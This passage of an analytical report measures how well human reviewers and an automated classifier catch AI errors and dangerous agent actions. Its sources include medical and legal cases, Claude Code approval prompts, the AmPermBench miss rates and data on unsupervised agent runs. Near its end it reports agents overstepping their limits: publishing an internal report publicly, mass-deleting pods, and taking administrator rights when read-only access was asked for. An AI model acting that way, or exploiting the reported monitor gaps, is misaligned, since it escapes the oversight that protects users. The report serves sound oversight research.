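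That comparison favors the model, because the questions came from medical question sets and each had one correct answer. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient and knows things that nobody has typed in. The result also depends on the model being good, since physicians can add little to answers that are better than their own. Trials with more realistic cases found a similar but weaker pattern. *AI Consilium* reports that a 2025 trial of treatment decisions and a 2026 trial of diagnosis both found that physicians did better with a language model than without one, but neither found that physicians using the model did reliably better than the model alone.

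The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also had an advantage that many reviewers lack, because they wrote down their own answer before they saw the model's. A reviewer who opens a finished draft has no earlier answer to compare it with. However, people answering test questions have less reason to be careful than people treating patients. The factor of 1.5 was measured on one task, and a hospital's own staff could easily do better or worse.

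### When people do better

Some studies find much weaker effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. The comparable figure for the dermatologists is 17 of 92 (18%). Neither figure includes every missed error, because both leave out cases in which the person would have been wrong without the AI.

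Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the research contradictory. Many studies report automation bias, others find little or none, and studies of experts in their own field disagree even when the systems give advice in similar ways. Some overloaded people accept whatever the system recommends, while others stop using it. Ziadeh and Knoche say nobody yet knows why people respond differently. They suspect that researchers describe their tasks too vaguely and test too few of the people who would use the system.

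Experience seems to help people resist bad advice. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on simulated breast-imaging cases and found that those with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, though the researchers caution that the sample was small. Experience may not help with rare errors. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which rarity affected radiologists and airport security officers much as it affected novices.

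*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. This would explain a more encouraging result from *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, a randomised trial in which medical instructors corrected most of the errors in AI-written summaries of their feedback to students. The instructors presumably remembered what they had told the student, so they could check the summary against their memory. However, the researchers examined only a small sample of summaries, and errors in them were rare.

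People also reject a lot of AI output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals in New York whose records system drafted replies to patients' messages. They used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. Low use limits the harm that a bad draft can do, but it doesn't measure how often people notice errors. A doctor may ignore one draft because it is too long, then send the next one with a mistake in it.

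Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability might make reviewers more careful. Lawyers are a rough test of how much it helps, because they sign what they file, judges can fine them, and their opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions from around the world that deal with invented citations and other material fabricated by AI. His collection held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

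Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, who are users in the sense of the previous section and often lack the training to judge a legal citation. But Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of confirmed and suspected incidents, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear, but warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes.

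Each of the roughly 800 cases involving lawyers is a failure of professional review, since a person responsible for the document let an invented authority through. The miss rate cannot be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers found and deleted before filing. If lawyers catch 99% of them, 800 misses would mean 80,000 drafts with invented citations and a risk reduction factor of 100. If they catch half, there were 1,600 such drafts and the factor is two. The database is compatible with either. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Judges and opponents must also have overlooked some invented cases, so the true number of misses is higher than the database shows.

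Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The quarterly count has also fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are facing fewer invented citations, and the decline is weak evidence that they have become better at catching them.

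The filings show that accountability does not guarantee that people will make even an easy check. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers a free tool for looking up citations. Lawyers who file invented cases have usually not checked the citations at all, rather than checked them and missed the error.

Other mistakes take more than a lookup to find. Hicks explains that a model can cite a real case for a point it does not support, which a lawyer will discover only by reading the case. It can rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned, which a lawyer needs a specialised database to discover. It can also concede a point that the client did not need to give up, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions or made unnecessary concessions. A lawyer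 could confirm that every case cited in a brief exists and still file it with one of these mistakes.

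## What approval prompts catch

In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Because each action waits for the developer's answer, this is review in the strict sense, repeated dozens of times a day. The developer usually has one line of text to judge and a task to get back to, whereas a lawyer can check a brief against other documents for as long as it takes.

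Anthropic has also built an auto mode that replaces the developer's approval with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each of the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, after an experiment that tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,053 paid testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because the experimenters had changed only the text of the prompt. As in the surprise tests on drivers, each person faced the problem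 once, without warning.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that it had let through, so their refusals would have added almost nothing to it. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

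| Safeguard | Catch rate | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous commands that go ahead, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator, as usually credited | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Classifier | 89% | 9.1 | 11 |
| Tester, early in a session | about 17% | 1.2 | 83 |
| Tester, all sessions | 13.6% | 1.16 | 86 |
| Tester, after 50 prompts | about 5% | 1.05 | 95 |

There were enough testers that the 95% confidence interval for the overall catch rate is narrow, about 12% to 16%, which keeps the risk reduction factor below 1.2. If the operator in the fuel tank example performed like these testers, the automatic shut-off would still need a factor of about 1,730, instead of 200 with the usual credit, and would stay in SIL 3. On the automotive scale, a catch rate of 13.6% is well within class C3, and even the classifier's 89% would just miss C2.

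Answering approval prompts is a different job from responding to alarms in a plant control room. Alarms should be rare and mean that something is wrong, whereas approval prompts appear whether or not anything is wrong.

The testers were all at the keyboard, and the command waited for their answer, so most of the misses must have come from testers not recognising the danger or not caring about it. The experiment cannot separate the two, because it also counts a miss when a tester noticed the problem but clicked "allow" anyway, with nothing of their own at risk.

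### Would real users do better?

Developers working in their own code should catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because they have files to lose and know which commands are normal for the project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and faced clearly dangerous commands, which probably made their catch rate higher than it would be in ordinary use.

Real users would have to do far better than the testers to change the conclusion. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, their catch rate would be 41% and their risk reduction factor 1.7.

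Data from real users are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who never read them would approve 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But plans are written in ordinary language, and a user may reject a harmless one because they would rather do the job another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern. Asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% mentioned that it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and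 only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is about the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

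This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in skill or in the work they do. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because those sessions ran longer, both modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work longer without interruption. In the same article as its safety results, Anthropic reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the mode resists malicious instructions.

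### People who expect a threat

Other researchers have measured approval decisions without selling a replacement for them, and their participants did better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, which gives a risk reduction factor of about three.

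Players had two advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew the game was testing whether they could catch threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the testers missed 86%, far more than people in the visual search experiments missed even when targets were rarest. The players' expectation of a threat, and perhaps their wish to win, probably explain part of the gap.

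The players' miss rate depended heavily on the type of threat:

| Type of command | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% | 4.2 |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% | 3.0 |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% | 2.9 |

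A safety case that cited only the first row could come close to the usual operator credit. Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. When asked to approve a routine command that clears out old build files, players refused 45% of the time. Blocking a safe command loses a few points in a game, but in real work each refusal delays the job, which gives people a reason to stop refusing.

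People without a technical background face similar decisions when an agent handles their email, travel and shopping. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were prompted to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, which reduced the number that went through by a factor of 2.5.

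For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. The difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that filtering out safe prompts is enough to make people read the rest more carefully.

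A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. Most decisions therefore still went to approval prompts, where the group approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of such actions, reducing the number that got through by a factor of about 1.7.

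The measured catch rate also depends on what counts as a miss. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. If that action is excluded, the group's catch rate is about 68% and its factor rises to 3.1.

### Prompts that hide the consequences

Some approval prompts do not give even a careful person enough information to know that they should refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not its effect on the files.

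Wauters included three commands of this kind in the game. Players approved the worst of them 64.7% of the time, although the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. The miss rate across all three was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other commands that send data out or run unknown code.

An earlier step can also make a request unsafe. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives no reason to refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helps people catch such cases. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four displays and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

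| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Risk reduction factor | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 1.8 | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 2.3 | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 3.1 | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 4.1 | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

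Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from the full log to the single statement could be chance, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven out of 30 with either display.

The displays made people more cautious and also raised their sensitivity. Calculated from the approval rates, *d*′ is about 1.3 for the short description and about 1.8 for the best display.

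These figures can be used to estimate roughly how the same people would do when threats are rare. Suppose that one request in 100 is unsafe and that a reviewer treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula for the best threshold, a reviewer with the short description should catch about 12% of unsafe requests, and one with the best display about 34%, which give risk reduction factors of 1.1 and 1.5. The 12% is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Some of that agreement is luck, because the tasks differ and the ten-to-one weighting is a guess, but the calculation shows that reviewers can have a catch rate this low without being lazy.

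### Careful developers and careless approvals

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that assessors can't infer much about how carefully developers review approval prompts from how carefully they review code. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve each of seven kinds of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspect line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review.

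Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. These percentages are self-reported, so they can't be turned into miss rates.

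In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that people judge a request partly by its scope, risk and fit with the task, and scrutinize it less when they trust the agent or are short of time. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and advise toolmakers against treating them as a settled preference. If a program learns from a tired user that a certain command is always acceptable, it will repeat that user's mistaken approvals without asking.

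### How often the classifier misses

The classifier's factor of 9.1 also depends on the test. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a test on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The classifier missed 17% of them, a factor of only 5.9. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, a factor between 3 and 11. The 11% from August falls inside that range, so the two results do not show that the classifier improved in the meantime.

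In designing the tool, Anthropic faced the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as any reviewer. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted a risk reduction factor below the first stage's 15 or so to avoid constantly interrupting people's work.

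In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that for people who approve each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness with AmPermBench, a stress test of 128 requests for routine computer maintenance. Many are deliberately vague, such as a request to cancel the user's old jobs on a shared system where other people's jobs have similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things the user had not authorised it to touch. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

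Part of that total comes from the design of auto mode, which allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier because the user can inspect and undo them later. Such edits made up 51 of the unauthorised actions. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked, or 70.3%. It also blocked almost a third of the permitted actions it checked.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
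|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 17.5 |
| 1,053 commands in the August experiment | 11.0% | 9.1 |
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% | 5.9 |
| 91 unauthorised actions in AmPermBench that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 1.4 |
| All 142 unauthorised actions in AmPermBench | 81.0% | 1.2 |

Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also ran each request only once, with one model, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the setting it protects, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

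The factors in the table vary too widely to quote a single one for the classifier, and the same is true of the game results for people. A deployer whose agents mostly run standard commands might reasonably expect a factor near nine, but one whose agents clean up shared systems on vague instructions should expect a much lower factor.

Vague instructions are also where people can help most, because the user knows which jobs are theirs and what they meant by "old". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who sees a few such requests a week, each with its consequences explained, is better placed to judge them than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session. To credit that engineer's review as risk reduction, the company would have to plant unauthorised changes among the real requests and count how many the engineer refuses.

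## Time and means to step in when agents run unsupervised

A user who turns approval prompts off becomes a supervisor, and the agent carries on whether or not anybody is watching. A supervisor can prevent harm only if they are present, learn of the problem early enough and have a control that works. For someone who is present, the timing condition is

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *T*

Here *t*₁ is the time the person takes to notice the problem, *t*₂ is the time they take to decide and act, and *t*₃ is the time the system takes to respond. *T* is the time from the first sign of trouble until nobody can prevent the harm. The credit for supervision depends on how often *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ is less than *T*. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars.

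### How long drivers need

At automation level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on this hand-over. It defines take-over time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. An earlier analysis it cites covered 520 take-overs and found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 98 metres in that time. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

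Most drivers are quicker than the average and a few are much slower, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many people behind. In one study in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, the shares would be roughly these:

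| Time the car allows | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 5 seconds | 29% |
| 6.7 seconds | 10% |
| 10 seconds | 1% |

The car would have to allow nearly seven seconds for 90% of these drivers to begin to respond, the share ISO 26262 requires for class C2, and a little over ten seconds for 99%, the share required for C1. Drivers also need to understand the situation, so take-over time alone does not establish that a take-over is safe, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driving on real roads.

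Some drivers take over faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers recorded. These were probably test drivers who were watching for trouble, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over. More time helps only up to a point, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer.

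All these figures are for cases where the car issues a takeover request. At level 2, where drivers supervise constantly, they often intervene without one. They have to notice the problem unaided, and researchers have no starting point from which to measure *t*₁. The real-road study measures backwards from the moment the assistance disengaged, so it cannot reveal hazards the driver never noticed.

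A driver can also be ready to act but wrong about what the car is doing. Researchers call this mode confusion and first studied it in airline pilots. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025) describes three on-road studies of Tesla's Model S. In one, the researcher drove the car for six months and found that mode confusion was the most frequent problem, partly because the automation lever was directly below the turn signal lever. Another found it in drivers who were alert and wanted to stay in control. In the third, some participants believed the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often realised their mistake only when a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. None of these incidents led to a hazard, but a driver who thinks the car is steering may not respond until it drifts out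 of its lane, when most of the time to step in has gone.

### What the rules require of the car

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules for many countries. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires car makers to keep the actions of level 2 systems controllable, rather than relying on drivers to keep themselves ready. Car makers have to allow for the driver's reaction time, for instance by limiting how hard the system can steer. A driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift a five-kilogram bag.

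The car must also watch the driver's hands and eyes. If a driver looks away from the road at more than 10 kilometres an hour and does not look back, the regulation sets these latest times:

| Seconds after the driver looks away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Ask more insistently, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
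| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 650 metres in 18 seconds, so this sequence may not help a driver who looks away just before a hazard appears. It mainly limits how long a driver can be absent, which makes it more likely that someone is present when needed. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot tell whether a driver watching the road is thinking about something else. It also warns that drivers are likely to supervise less as the system gets better.

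UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 driving on motorways. While the car drives itself, it must confirm that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a request and keeps driving. It must make the request more urgent within four seconds and normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping by itself. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

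Ten seconds is about what 99% of the older readers in the example would need. The more important protection is that the car stops if nobody responds. A driver who sleeps through the request wakes up in a stationary car, possibly in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but much less so than a moving car with nobody in control. Because the driver is not the last safeguard, the car's makers can rely on the driver less.

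Regulators are also asking more of drivers who supervise. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes that let level 2 cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group that considers the technology risky. Norway's representative worried that the changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. Under the 2024 regulation, the car should give at least three seconds' notice, where possible, before a manoeuvre it initiates. That is hardly more than the average take-over time at level 3, although level 2 drivers should respond faster because they are supposed to be watching.

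### How long agents run alone

An AI agent can work while no one is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. During the day, the same engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. Anthropic published the story to promote auto mode, so it describes a satisfied customer rather than a typical one. The article also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

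Most runs are much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more closely defined work.

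Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, with data up to April 2026, puts the same threshold at 94 minutes. Jellyfish sells software that measures engineering teams, and its customers may differ from Claude Code users in general, so the two studies do not establish that the longest runs doubled again. The reported run times also include waiting, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

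Anthropic's study also estimated how often a person was involved when other companies' software used Anthropic's models. Claude judged this from context for each of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or looking up a record. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

These shares put a ceiling on what people could contribute, because nobody can stop an action while they are absent. This table assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over the tool calls in each row:

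| Tool calls | Person involved | Highest possible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest tasks | 87% | 7.7 |
| All tasks | 73% | 3.7 |
| Most complex tasks | 67% | 3.0 |

None of the rows reaches the factor of ten that companies claim for a plant operator. The true ceilings are probably lower, because Anthropic checked the results by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But some customers may have staff who check the work later, and Anthropic cannot observe this.

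Claude Code users can turn off permission prompts in its settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, as of June 2026. Its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, but the prompts never appear in sessions that bypass permission checks. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the overall catch rate would be about 10%.

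Other users remove only some of the prompts. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent to allowing everything, since the agent can write a program that does whatever the rule was meant to exclude.

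Such rules can create an equivalent of mode confusion. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer might leave auto mode before working on a live database in order to approve each command personally. If they once allowed all Python programs and have forgotten, the agent can change the database through a Python program without asking. The developer would believe they were reviewing every action, and the screen might not show otherwise. UNECE reduces this risk in cars by requiring assistance to be off at the start of every drive, whatever the driver chose last time.

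### Watching, or no longer looking

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

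The same figures could also mean that many experienced users have stopped looking and interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. No category in the published list, which covers about two-thirds of interruptions, was specifically about stopping a dangerous action. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but users seem to interrupt mainly to get the work done properly.

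Anthropic offers further explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance, and new users may approve each action because that was then the default setting. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct, or they may have been looking less closely, and the count alone doesn't show which.

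The average also doesn't show how supervision differs between short and long turns. Someone who interrupts a 45-second turn has probably been at the screen throughout. Jellyfish classed supervision as low if a person was active for at most 30% of a turn, and found this in 9% of the shorter turns but 83% of the longest. Its measure depends on visible activity, so it would rate supervision as low even if a developer silently watched for an hour. Still, few people are likely to watch a program for an hour and a half without typing anything. At Garner Health, another of Vorwerck's examples, a manager described not having to monitor agents for hours as a relief.

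Each interpretation is probably right for some turns. A company could reasonably assume that a developer is present during a two-minute task, but it would need separate evidence for a two-hour one. Even when a developer is present, the interruption rate doesn't show what share of problems they catch, because the number of times they needed to step in is unknown.

### Whether a stop can arrive in time

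Claude Code has a stop control, since a user can interrupt it while it is working. In auto mode, it also stops by itself and goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's coding agent Codex likewise has a mode with automatic review and another with full access, but a permission mode determines which actions can go ahead, which is different from halting one that has started.

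A control is useless if the harm happens too fast for anyone to use it. Process engineers want an operator to have at least several minutes to respond to an alarm. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so *T* is close to zero, and even a developer watching the screen will see the deletion only after it has happened. For a single destructive command, only a check beforehand can help. Users who turn off approval prompts give up that check, and interrupting the agent more often cannot make up for it.

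Three near misses inside Anthropic show how the timing varies. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier prevented all three. It also chose them to demonstrate the product, so they are evidence of the situations a supervisor would face, not of how often agents cause harm.

In one case, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The user's request was harmless, but the report would have become public as soon as the page went up. Even a quick deletion might have been too late if somebody had already copied it.

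In another, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Harm on this scale may take long enough for a person to limit it. If the agent had shut down 20 pods a second, for example, a supervisor who stopped it after half a minute would have saved 70% of them. But stopping the agent would not necessarily cancel deletions it had already passed to another system. The time until those deletions stop belongs in *t*₃, and the supervisor may not know they exist.

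In the third, the request was for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A person would probably have had longer to step in here, because excessive permissions do harm only when used, and an administrator who noticed the next day could have withdrawn them.

A useful stop control for agents must do more than interrupt the current session. UNECE requires that drivers of level 3 cars can always see how to switch the system off and cannot do so by accident. The owner of an agent working overnight would also need to learn that something was wrong and be able to reach the control from anywhere. The control would have to halt any agents that the first one had started, along with the jobs they had queued.

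Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent that is uncertain can usually stop and wait. A coding agent that asks a question overnight does little harm by waiting until morning, so its owner has as long as they need to respond. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask, and found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This works only when the agent recognises that it should ask, and in all three near misses it did not do so before the classifier intervened.

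### Undoing instead of interrupting

A company that cannot make people react faster can often lengthen *T*. Suppose an agent deletes a project folder at 1 a.m. and the folder's owner notices at 9 a.m. If the deletion is permanent, the owner is too late. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, the owner has 30 days to notice and restore the folder, so it doesn't matter whether they can react in two seconds or ten.

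Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is small partly because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can test and inspect changes before release. In areas such as customer service or finance, more of an agent's actions may reach other people immediately.

Even a small share of irreversible actions can add up. If an agent takes 500 actions overnight and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the run will contain four on average, and few runs will contain none. The share also describes only single actions, because Anthropic could not connect the calls into longer sequences. Two reversible actions can together cause permanent harm, for instance if an agent moves a client list to a shared folder and then makes the folder public.

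Being able to undo an action also helps only if somebody finds the mistake in time. A wrong figure in a budget is easy to change, but the company may act on it for months before anyone looks. The owner needs a record of what the agent did and a reason to check it while the mistake can still be undone. Backups have to be somewhere the agent can't change them, since an agent that can delete a folder may be able to delete the copy.

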